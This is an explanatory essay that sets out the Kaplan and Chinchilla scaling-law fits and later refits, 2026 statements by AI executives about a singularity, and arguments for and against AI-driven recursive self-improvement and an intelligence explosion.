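# Do scaling laws still predict returns from larger training runs, and is an AI singularity a supported forecast?

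## Training runs, loss, and what people mean by a singularity

Scaling laws are formulas that estimate how accurately a language model will predict text, based on the model's size, the amount of text it learns from and the computing power used to train it. Researchers find them by training many models of different sizes and fitting a curve to the results. Since about 2020, AI companies have relied on these curves when deciding whether a bigger and more expensive model is worth building. The technological singularity is an older and vaguer idea, with roots in mathematics and science fiction. It refers to a time when machines improve so fast that people can no longer follow or steer events. In 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies said that this time had come or was near. Whether larger training runs still bring worthwhile gains is a separate question from whether a singularity is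 near, and a few terms are needed to keep the two apart.

### The basic terms

A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a very large mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for every token that might come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word ("unhelpful" might be two or three tokens). The function contains adjustable numbers called parameters, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them. A training run is one complete process of setting the parameters with a fixed amount of computing power. Software feeds the model text, compares its probabilities with the token that actually came next, adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

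Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For a standard language model, it is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which would take about 190,000 years on a computer that does a trillion operations a second. AI companies finish in weeks or months by running thousands of specialised chips at once.

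Loss is the model's average error in predicting text it has not seen, and lower is better. If a sentence begins "She poured milk into her" and the next word is "coffee", a model that gave "coffee" a probability of one half has a loss of about 0.69 on that word (the negative natural logarithm of 0.5), and a model that gave it one chance in ten has a loss of about 2.30. Scaling laws predict the average over millions of such cases. Part of that average, called the irreducible loss, never goes away, because even a perfect model could not be sure that the next word was "coffee" and not "tea".

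Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text of every kind. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model attempts tasks such as solving a mathematics problem or repairing a program, and software adjusts the model's parameters according to the score. Inference compute is the computing power that a finished model uses while answering. Models that reason at length before answering usually do better without having learned anything extra, just as a student usually does better on an exam with three hours than with ten minutes. Algorithmic efficiency describes how little compute a training method needs to reach a given level of ability.

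Researchers measure ability, as opposed to loss, with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a marking scheme. A single benchmark stops being informative once strong models get nearly everything right, so a capability index combines many benchmarks into one score. The research group Epoch AI publishes one such index, the ECI, which the economics blog Noahpinion describes as the most common measure of AI capabilities. The AI company Anthropic has an internal version, the AECI.

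### Three claims about scaling

A company that spends ten times as much on a training run wants a model that writes better programs or gives better advice. Many arguments about scaling go wrong in moving from lower loss to these practical gains. The philosopher Toby Ord separates three claims that people tend to merge. The first is the scaling law itself, which concerns loss on text drawn from the same sources as the training data. The second is that developers keep increasing the compute they use to pretrain their leading models by some factor each year. The third concerns the practical value of each tenfold increase in pretraining compute.

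Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. For example, a scaling law may correctly predict that spending ten times as much will lower loss from 2.0 to 1.9, but a lawyer using the model may still notice no difference. The claims also need different evidence. Measured loss curves help test the law, and estimates of chip numbers and training times help show how compute is growing, but only benchmarks, sales and users' experience help show the value.

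Ord thinks the scaling law may well hold, with no kink in the curve. He also thinks that the yearly increase in training compute for leading models has dropped from more than tenfold to less than threefold, and that each tenfold increase is now less valuable, possibly because developers had already used all the books and had only poorer text left to add. By "scaling" he means only adding more chips, so he counts getting more out of a pretraining run of the same size as a different kind of progress. The claims that scaling has stalled and that the scaling laws are intact may therefore both be true.

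### Good, Vinge and the vertical asymptote

The word "singularity" is less clearly defined, since people use it to mean different kinds of things. One meaning goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, quotes the passage. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and "the intelligence of man would be left far behind".

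The argument requires this step to repeat, with each machine building a better successor, a process now called recursive self-improvement (RSI). *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the term broadly, to include cases where people still do almost all the work, cases where AI only speeds up progress by some multiple, and cases where the gains soon fade. By that definition, a laboratory whose AI writes part of the code for its next model already has some RSI. This does not mean an explosion is under way, because the gains could grow or shrink with each round. Good, however, wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine of the kind he imagined existed.

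The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge established "Singularity" as a term in discussions of technology. In his stories, according to Noahpinion, the kind of intelligence explosion Good described usually causes it, and Vinge expected the real event between about 2005 and 2030. The word refers to a limit on foresight, because people cannot predict what minds far better than their own will do, much as an observer outside a black hole cannot see past its event horizon. Vinge also thought that if the event was possible, nobody could stop it. In a 1993 essay, he argued that every advance in automation gives such a competitive advantage that a government banning it would only ensure that someone else developed it first. The futurist Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a wider public with his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, which predicted that AI would reach human level around 2029 and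 that people and computers would merge around 2045.

The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who points out that someone falling into a black hole crosses the event horizon while everything still seems the same. If an AI singularity is like that, people living through it could not tell from daily life whether they had crossed the line, so a claim to have crossed it would be hard to check.

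In mathematics, a quantity has a singularity at some date if it grows past every finite level before that date, so that its graph climbs towards a vertical line. Exponential growth doesn't produce a singularity, because something that doubles every year is still finite at every date. But if the first doubling takes a year, the second six months, the third three months, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into two years, and the quantity has a singularity at the end of the second year.

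Growth can also speed up without ever reaching such a line. If successive doublings take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, their total time grows without limit, so the quantity stays finite at every date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* highlights this neglected class of growth, which is faster than exponential but has no singularity. The paper also expresses doubt that anyone in the field believes a real ability will become infinite. A model with a singularity may describe part of the path well, but factors outside the model must begin to determine growth by the date of the singularity at the latest.

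### What Musk, Altman and Hassabis said in 2026

Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, referred to the singularity repeatedly in 2026. In one January post he wrote "we have entered the Singularity", and in another he called 2026 "the year of the Singularity" (Electrek, 2026). In a podcast interview with the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis that month, he compared the singularity to an event horizon, a point of no return, and said AI was growing exponentially because of better algorithms, chips and data (LaPresse, 2026). He was more guarded on 31 January, when he wrote "Just the very early stages of the singularity" about Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post messages to one another (Fortune, 2026). In late July he wrote "AI is already superhuman at many things. We are in the Singularity" (Axios, *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, 2026).

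Musk made his strongest statement on 22 November, two days after Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity", Musk wrote, a line that El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* uses in its headline. This claim is about how able AI has become, and it has little bearing on whether progress is running away. Noahpinion argues that AI went from failing at simple addition to solving problems that had defeated every mathematician within about three years without an intelligence explosion. If that pace held steady, AI would be superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years, still without an explosion. The exponential growth that Musk described in January is not a singularity in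 the mathematical sense either.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said "We are now, like, in the singularity" and then "This is the moment" in Morse's *Sam Altman* (2026), an episode of the podcast Relentless released on 25 July. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (2026) compares this with Altman's June 2025 essay, "The Gentle Singularity", which argued that the change would come gradually, with each new ability soon becoming routine. The essay also said that humanity was already past the event horizon, as Khaleej Times' *What is the AI singularity?* (2026) notes. Khaleej Times cautions against taking the podcast remark as confirmation that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human mental abilities, or a system that could improve itself without end.

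Altman does not seem to mean a loss of human control either. In November he said that he strongly disagreed with gradually handing control to AI, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. His singularity would then be one in which people stay in charge and life goes on much as before. Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that any new AI capability could be taken as another sign that such a singularity has arrived. It is hard to think of an observation that would count against the claim.

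Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, closed the company's developer conference on 19 May. He said that people looking back would realise that "we were standing in the foothills of the singularity" (Reece 2026). Press reports often shortened this to a statement about the present. A few hours later, he told Semafor that he had chosen the phrase deliberately, after some debate (*DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*).

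Unlike Musk in his posts and Altman in his podcast remark, Hassabis also explained what he meant by the singularity. In a talk at Stanford the same week, he said he meant the era around the arrival of AGI, which he expected in about 2030, give or take a year (Stanford GSB, 2026). La Gaceta's *Cómo piensa Demis Hassabis, el Premio Nobel de Google* reports that he told an audience at the conference that AGI would change civilisation so much that nobody could predict with certainty what would follow, and that he did not expect superintelligence to arrive on one particular day. His meaning is fairly close to Vinge's, except that Vinge's singularity is sudden.

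Hassabis was cautious about self-improvement. In Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he called his terms "a little bit provocative", chosen partly to make governments and economists prepare, and said that what he saw so far was "soft self-improvement", in which coding agents make engineers much more productive. An online summary of a Bloomberg interview in January, a weaker source, says he dismissed Musk's talk of a singularity as very premature. If the summary is accurate, he may not have changed his mind by May, since being in the foothills of a singularity means it is still ahead.

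None of the three said that AI ability would become infinite at some date. The industry also had not closed Good's loop when Altman and Musk spoke in July. In early August, Axios noted that people still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, avoids the word "singularity" and prefers "the AI exponential".

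### Why scaling and the singularity are separate questions

A scaling law relates loss to parameters, tokens and compute, but it does not predict how quickly developers will move along the curve, which depends on money, chips and ideas. Suppose every tenfold increase in compute adds ten points to a capability index. Returns then diminish steeply, because each ten-point gain requires ten times as much compute as the last. If developers increase compute tenfold every two years, the index still rises by a steady five points a year. If money or chips run short and each tenfold increase takes twice as long as the one before, the index rises half as fast over each successive ten points.

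If AI systems instead discover better training methods, the same chips could do the work of ten times as many. Suppose each such gain takes half as long as the one before, so the first takes two years, the second one year, and the third six months. In theory, the index would then pass every level within four years. The rule relating compute to points, including its diminishing returns, is the same in every case.

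It works in the other direction too. Larger runs could stop being worth their price while better methods, more RL or more inference compute carried progress on, quickly or slowly. The answers can therefore combine in four ways:

- Larger runs pay and progress does not run away: companies keep buying bigger runs, users notice the gains, and ability climbs about as fast as budgets and chip supplies allow.
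- Larger runs pay and progress runs away: bigger runs produce systems that are good at AI research, and each generation arrives sooner after the last.
- Larger runs stop paying and progress runs away: extra size brings little, but AI systems improve training methods so quickly that ability leaps ahead on much the same hardware.
- Larger runs stop paying and progress does not run away: bigger models disappoint, and progress continues only as fast as other improvements can carry it, or fades.

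## What scaling laws predict about a larger training run

Forecasts of what a larger training run will achieve are mostly based on two studies, one from OpenAI in 2020 and one from DeepMind in 2022. Both teams used many fairly small models to predict the loss of models too expensive to train more than once or twice. Both found that loss falls smoothly as compute grows, but they gave developers very different advice on how to use it.

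### The OpenAI and DeepMind experiments

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. Their models had from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, and their datasets had from 22 million to 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The loss followed a power law, which means multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by a fixed factor. With plenty of text, doubling the number of parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95, whether from one million to two million or from 500 million to a billion. Ten times the compute, allocated as well as possible, multiplied the loss by about 0.89. The network's shape (many narrow layers or a few wide ones) made little difference.

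According to these fits, a developer with more compute should spend most of it on a bigger model. The best number of parameters grew as compute to the power 0.73, and the number of tokens as compute to the power 0.27. With ten times the compute, the best model was about five times larger and trained on about twice as much text. Many developers also favored larger models over more text. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, were each trained on about 300 billion tokens.

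Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) reached a different answer in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best split of compute between parameters and tokens in three ways. First, they trained each size of model for four different lengths of time and found which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets and tried many model sizes within each. Loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because a model that is too small lacks the capacity to learn much from the text, and one that is too large uses up the budget before it has seen enough text. Third, they fitted a single formula to all the results. The three methods estimated that the best number of parameters grows as compute raised to the power of 0.50,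 0.49 and 0.46, so parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate.

The DeepMind team tested this advice by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Gopher, and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against 60.0% for Gopher. This was a demanding test because Gopher's budget was nearly 200 times the largest of the nine budgets in the valley experiment. But it compared only two large models, and Chinchilla also benefited from a better training algorithm, so the result is stronger evidence for using more text than for the exact curve.

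Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement partly to the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers normally lower it during a run. The OpenAI team used the same schedule for every run and treated losses measured partway through as the results of shorter runs. A model's loss is higher mid-schedule than it would be if the schedule had ended at that point, so this method overstated the losses of shorter runs. Many of the OpenAI models also had fewer than 100 million parameters, and trends among very small models differ somewhat from those among larger ones.

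A later experiment suggests that OpenAI's and DeepMind's results differed because of how OpenAI counted parameters. OpenAI left out the embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary and makes up a large share of a small model but very little of a large one. Leaving it out makes small models look smaller than they are, so the best model size seems to grow faster with compute than it does. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, trained small two-layer transformers and counted the parameters both ways. When they included the table, the best parameter and token counts grew at almost the same rate, as DeepMind had found. When they left it out, the exponent for parameters was 0.74, close to OpenAI's 0.73. They got both results without changing the learning-rate schedule, though they say the schedule may matter more in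 deeper models.

### The loss formula and the best split of compute

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted has become the standard one:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the predicted loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens.
- E is the irreducible loss.
- A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from having a limited number of parameters.
- B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from having a limited amount of text.
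- A and B set the size of these two extra losses, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink.

The parameter term and the data term together make up the reducible loss. If α is 0.34, making the model ten times larger cuts the parameter term to 46% of its previous value but leaves the data term unchanged. Enlarging the model without adding training text therefore lowers the loss by less and less, as does adding text without enlarging the model.

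A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to trade one off against the other. Since compute C is about 6ND, choosing N also fixes D at C/(6N), and the formula becomes:

L = E + A/N^α + B(6N/C)^β

As N grows, the middle term falls and the last term rises. The loss is lowest where the two changes cancel out, which a little calculus (setting the derivative with respect to N to zero) puts at:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

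At this point, one per cent more parameters would lower the loss by exactly as much as one per cent more tokens. Solving for N and D gives the best split:

N = G(C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G)(C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

If α and β are equal, both powers are one half, and ten times the compute should go on about 3.2 times the parameters and 3.2 times the tokens. Putting the best N and D back into the formula shows that the parameter term and the data term now shrink at the same rate. The reducible loss is therefore itself a power law in compute, with K standing for a constant:

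L − E = K × C^(−αβ/(α+β))

The combined exponent αβ/(α+β) is always smaller than both α and β, because extra compute has to be split between more parameters and more tokens.

### What 10, 100 and 1,000 times the compute would bring

Hoffmann and colleagues reported α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, which give a combined exponent of 0.34 × 0.28 / 0.62, or about 0.154. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.154), leaving about 70% of it.

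These exponents were a little off. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 245 of the original results from the positions and colours of the dots in one of the DeepMind paper's charts. They dropped five outliers and refitted the same formula, getting α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, which give a combined exponent of about 0.178. With that exponent, ten times the compute leaves 66% of the reducible loss.

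The table below applies both fits to larger and larger runs, starting from Chinchilla's compute. Each fit uses its own irreducible loss (1.69 in the published version and 1.82 in the refit) and its own best split of compute between parameters and training data.

| Compute, relative to Chinchilla | Reducible loss left, published fit | Reducible loss left, refit | Total loss, published fit | Total loss, refit |
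|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 100% | 100% | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| 10× | 70% | 66% | 1.85 | 1.92 |
| 100× | 49% | 44% | 1.80 | 1.89 |
| 1,000× | 35% | 29% | 1.77 | 1.86 |

In the refit, the first tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.053, the second by 0.035, and the third by 0.023. Each step also takes ten times as much compute as the one before, so the improvement per unit of compute falls about fifteenfold with each step. These figures all follow exactly from the scaling law, so diminishing returns alone are not evidence that it has broken down.

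The bigger runs also need much more text. At 1,000 times Chinchilla's compute, the optimal model under the refit has about 2.5 trillion parameters and is trained on about 39 trillion tokens.

Halving the reducible loss takes about 91 times the compute with the published exponents and about 49 times with the refitted ones, even though the two fits look similar in the table. For the same increase in compute, the refit predicts a larger percentage drop in reducible loss but a smaller drop in total loss, because its higher floor leaves less reducible loss to remove. With 1,000 times the compute, total loss falls by 0.11 in the refit and 0.15 in the published fit.

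The OpenAI equations, by contrast, had no floor. They predict an 11% cut in total loss for every tenfold increase in compute, while the refit predicts a cut of less than 3% for the first increase in the table and less than 2% for the next. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different text and different tokens. A law without a floor has to fail eventually, since no model can predict text perfectly, and Kaplan and colleagues said so. They estimated that beyond about 9 × 10²³ operations, give or take a factor of ten, their equation for compute would predict a lower loss than their equation for data allowed. Chinchilla used close to that much compute two years later. Barkeshli and colleagues show that leaving out the floor also distorts the fit. In one well-known series of models, it cut the estimated exponent for parameters almost in half.

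### How far a forecast depends on the fit

The DeepMind team's error was in the fitting, not the models. Their software searched for the values of A, B, E, α and β that best matched the measured losses, but a badly chosen setting made it stop too early, as one of the lead authors later confirmed. The paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which makes the data term about 13% too large for a training set of 100 billion tokens. Besiroglu and colleagues became suspicious because the reported margins of error were extremely narrow. DeepMind would have needed about 600,000 training runs to justify them, and had probably done fewer than 500.

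Because of the mistake, the published formula implied about 70 training tokens per parameter for a model on Chinchilla's scale, according to Besiroglu and colleagues. The DeepMind team's other two methods gave about 20, which is also roughly the ratio used to train Chinchilla. The refit gives about 20 too, so the three methods now agree.

*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports another fit to the same data, using 217 of the smaller runs. In it, α is about 0.35 and β is 0.44 or 0.46, depending on whether the software compares the losses or their logarithms. Ten times the compute would then leave about 63% or 64% of the reducible loss. Forecasts from a single set of experiments thus range from 63% to 70% of the reducible loss remaining after the first tenfold increase, and the gap widens with each further increase.

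A formula can match the runs it was fitted to and still predict larger ones badly. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, Li and Maddison (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to all of DeepMind's runs in the valley experiment and found a good match. When they fitted it only to runs that used less compute and predicted the larger ones across a fiftyfold gap in compute, the predictions were clearly worse, and they got worse still as the gap widened. Li and Maddison propose a different model, which imitates the steps of training and accounts for how much text the network processes before each adjustment. It predicted losses better at up to 1,000 times the compute of the runs it was fitted to. But their own networks had at most 2 billion parameters, so it is hard to know how well this would work for today's largest runs.

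A deeper problem is that equally good fits to the same training runs can give very different predictions for larger runs. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula in the usual way to four collections of runs from earlier studies, then looked for other values of its five constants that matched the same runs at least as well. They compared the resulting curves at 300 times the largest compute in the data. Depending on the collection, the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss. Even in the collection with the least disagreement, if one curve implied a price of $100 million for reaching that loss, another that matched the data equally well could imply $1.4 billion.

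Some of this spread comes from poor searching, since the usual method missed the best possible match in all four collections. But better software would not remove all of it. In an artificial example, Mlodozeniec and Frei allowed only curves provably within 1% of the best match, and two of these still differed by a factor of about 75. A forecast based on one fitted curve can therefore look much more certain than it is, especially when it reaches far beyond the data.

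The formula itself may also be wrong. In the standard version, extra text lowers the loss by the same amount whatever the model's size. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each model size in the Chinchilla data and found that β varied between about 0.3 and 0.6. The separate curves matched the data much better, though they had many more constants to adjust. *Skaling* (2026) instead combines the two terms as the OpenAI team did, so the benefit of extra text depends on model size. On the Farseer collection of runs, this cut the error on the most distant predictions from 9.8 to 1.6 when the fit used a limited selection of the runs, but only from 2.5 to 2.3 when it used them all. The choice of formula seems to matter most when the runs available for fitting are limited, which is also when developers most need a formula.

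### Why loss might follow a power law

Kaplan and colleagues had no theory to explain their curves and warned that, without one, it was hard to know when to trust them. One popular idea is that the curves get their shape from language itself. A few words are very common and a great many are rare, and their frequencies roughly follow a power law. Facts and habits of speech may be distributed in a similar way. If so, a model would learn the common patterns first and need more and more text to come across the rare ones, and learning each rare one would lower the average loss only slightly.

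*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) turns a related idea into a numerical prediction. Its theory covers the case in which the amount of text is the only limit, and it uses two measurements. The first is how much easier it becomes to guess the next token given more of the preceding text. The uncertainty that more context could still remove shrinks as n^(−g), where n is the number of preceding tokens and g depends on the text. The second is how quickly the statistical link between two tokens fades with distance. It falls as n^(−c), where n is now the distance between the two tokens.

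The argument then goes as follows:

1. Any link that a model picks up from D tokens of text has to stand out from random noise, and the noise shrinks as 1/√D.
2. A link between tokens n places apart stands out only if n^(−c) is larger than this noise. The greatest usable distance therefore grows as D^(1/(2c)).
3. A model that can use context only up to this distance has an extra loss of n^(−g), with n at its greatest usable value. This makes the extra loss shrink as D^(−g/(2c)).

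The predicted exponent for data is therefore g/(2c). For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by AI, g was 0.325 and c was 0.88, which gives 0.185. The prediction for a collection of Wikipedia articles was 0.141. The researchers then trained models on different amounts of each text, and the measured losses fell at about the predicted rates. The match is impressive because no constants in the theory were adjusted to fit the loss curves, although the researchers had to use trained language models to estimate g. In these experiments the usable distance was only a few tens of tokens. Leading models learn from trillions of tokens and can take in more than 100,000 at once, and nobody has shown that the same reasoning applies to them.

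Barkeshli and colleagues found that scaling laws can appear even when the data contain no power law. They made a random network of about 8,000 points joined by about 50,000 links, and generated sequences by stepping from each point to a random neighbour. They then trained a small transformer to predict the next point. Neither the network nor the sequences had a power-law pattern, yet the loss fell as a power law both with more parameters and with more data. An exponential curve fit the results much less well.

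They also trained models on sequences that were increasingly like real language. The exponent for parameters fell from about 0.98 for sequences based only on which word tends to follow which to about 0.50 for text written by a small two-layer language model. The exponent for data changed much less. The two studies are compatible if power laws arise quite generally when networks learn to predict sequences and the training data partly determine how steep they are. Both studies used small models, so this explanation is still tentative.

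Cleaning up the training data changes the scaling law, as expected if the data affect the exponents. Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained over 2,000 models, with up to 8 billion parameters, on 23 versions of the same kind of web text. Some versions left out duplicates or garbled pages, and in others an AI had rewritten the text. The exponents and other constants changed, and the best number of tokens per parameter varied by orders of magnitude. Some cleaning methods that worked best for small models did worse for larger ones. The changes did not always match existing theories.

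Long-range forecasts are difficult because developers keep changing their training text, and a curve fitted to last year's text may not apply to next year's model. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) caution in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, a review written for physicists, that scaling laws are not necessarily universal in the way physical laws are, and that even the power-law shape may partly result from overly rigid fitting formulas.

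### What the formula leaves out

The formula predicts average loss, not particular abilities, commercial value or dates. A fall in loss from 1.97 to 1.92 could come from slightly better guesses everywhere or from a large improvement on a rare kind of problem, such as a difficult proof. Kaplan and colleagues compared this to economic growth, which can be smooth overall without indicating which technologies are about to appear.

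*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for getting the lowest training loss from a fixed training budget. A company that expects millions of people to use a model also has to pay for every answer, and smaller models are cheaper to run. Developers therefore often train a small model on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, which raises the training bill for a given loss but lowers running costs.

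Finally, the formula's reliability depends on the range of experiments behind it. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed a slight bend in their results, with the smallest and largest runs implying different best model sizes, but they used straight power laws anyway. They also assumed that models would train on most of their text only once, which becomes harder to arrange as runs grow. The last row of the table above, at 1,000 times Chinchilla's compute, describes a run about 200,000 times larger than the biggest one in their valley experiment.

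## The case that AI progress will run away

Scaling formulas take the training method as fixed and predict what more compute would add. People who expect AI progress to run away think mostly about the method. They expect AI systems to take over the work of improving it, with each new system doing that work better and faster than the last. The argument usually goes like this:

1. Scaling has worked for years. Bigger runs and better methods took language models from unreliable arithmetic to research mathematics.
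2. AI now does much of the work of AI research, especially writing code and running experiments.
3. Better AI makes this research faster.
4. Faster research makes better AI, and the loop starts again.
5. Nobody has yet seen anything that would stop the loop before AI is far more able than people.

Williams (2026), a sceptic, writes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that people who expect this loop often hold two further beliefs. They expect it to quickly produce systems far better than the best humans at virtually every mental task, and they expect those systems to transform the world very soon after they arrive, whereas electricity took decades.

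### Yudkowsky and the returns on thinking

Good did not specify how large the gain from each round would be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, made this the central problem of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) and called the missing quantity the return on cognitive reinvestment. An AI can use its thinking to obtain more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, and the return is how much additional thinking these make possible.

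Yudkowsky illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones. Below 1, the reaction would have died out. At 1.0006, the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes, so Fermi could let the reactor run for 28 minutes before shutting it down. Growth was this slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the breakdown of short-lived fission products. If the immediate neutrons alone had led to 1.0006 new ones each, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of a feedback loop therefore depends on both how long each round takes and how much it returns. Yudkowsky did not offer the reactor as evidence about AI, and thought that nobody understood minds well enough to make a forecast as exact as Fermi's.

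He described three ways things could go:

- **Fizzle:** Many problems in computer science need exponentially more computing for each equal step in performance. If an AI puts in a million units of work and gets back the logarithm of that, it gains about 14 units. Adding those 14 to the million raises the next return by about 0.00001, so the loop goes nowhere.
- **Combustion:** The world economy is already full of clever people reinvesting what they gain, and it has grown roughly exponentially for decades. AI joins in gradually and raises the growth rate. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson.
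- **Explosion:** Human evolution did not need ten times as long for each new step in brainpower. No human inventor could spend the profits of agriculture or science on a larger brain or faster neurons, but an AI could do the equivalent, so it should improve much faster than people ever have.

The fizzle looks a lot like the diminishing returns in a scaling law. Someone who accepts scaling laws and still expects an explosion must think either that better methods avoid those diminishing returns or that a small fall in loss can bring a large gain in research ability. The evolutionary argument is inconclusive, because blind selection over millions of years may be a poor guide to what engineers can do. Yudkowsky called his own short version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified".

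### The argument in 2025 and 2026

Yudkowsky's explosion scenario centred on a single AI that rewrites its own software or acquires more hardware. In more recent versions, self-improvement happens inside AI companies, where many copies of a model do the work of engineers. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, expects the effective workforce of each leading laboratory to grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, almost all of it AI (*On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*).

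The best-known version is AI 2027, a 2025 scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. *Introducing AI 2027*, by Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, describes coding agents that improve gradually until they can speed up AI research substantially, which sets off an intelligence explosion that passes human level within months. Kokotajlo has some standing as a forecaster because his 2021 scenario for the next five years held up surprisingly well, as even Williams grants. By contrast, forecasters with strong general records gave AI only a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. That is a good reason to take people who hold this view seriously on how able AI will become, but neither forecast tested whether AI can speed up its own development.

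In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a chance of at least 60% that an AI could build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. He based his case on public measurements, which The Decoder reviews in *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. On a test of repairing real software, the success rate rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9%. In another test, models try to speed up the training program of a small language model. Anthropic's best model made it 2.9 times faster in May 2025 and 52 times faster in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. AI systems did less well when they had to finish training a partly trained model, with the best reaching about half the score of the versions people had made.

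Clark thinks these results matter because most AI research is "meat and potatoes" engineering, such as running larger experiments, fixing faults and adjusting settings. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tested an AI agent on this kind of work. He had spent months cutting the time needed to train a small chatbot to just over two hours. The agent cut it to one hour and 39 minutes in about a week, according to Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*. It chose better starting values and let the chatbot attend to a longer stretch of text. Karpathy said none of the changes was particularly novel, but he had missed them. The chatbot was only about as capable as a model from 2019.

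Paul Christiano, who helped invent a training technique behind ChatGPT, became much more worried in the autumn of 2026 for two reasons. AI was doing well at research problems in mathematics and computer science, and the evaluation group METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. Christiano found the doubling striking because it happened despite any diminishing returns and shortages of compute. He explained this in an interview that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarised in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. Mowshowitz drew a similar lesson in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and saw no clear bottleneck.

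### Patel's analogy with mathematics

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that AI will make similarly rapid progress in AI research as it has in mathematics. He used to think superintelligence was probably most of a decade away, but he changed his mind over about three months, largely because of the progress in mathematics. In 2023, language models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which carries a million-dollar prize, in 88 hours.

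The obvious objection is that AI is much better at proving things than at deciding what is worth proving. Toby Ord wrote that there was very little evidence that AI could ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel accepts this but thinks this weakness matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand, so a new theory is usually worth more to them than a long list of settled conjectures. AI companies mainly want to make training cheaper or models smarter, and they will use a method that works even if nobody knows why. Working through thousands of narrow problems would therefore be far more valuable in AI research than in mathematics.

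Patel also thinks that AI progress often comes from combining existing ideas, which current models do very well. His example is the transformer, which dates from 2017. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas believes people could have invented it two years earlier, since many researchers already saw the promise of its main ingredient, attention. This may well be true, but the right combination is much easier to spot in hindsight, and researchers in 2015 had many other promising ingredients to try.

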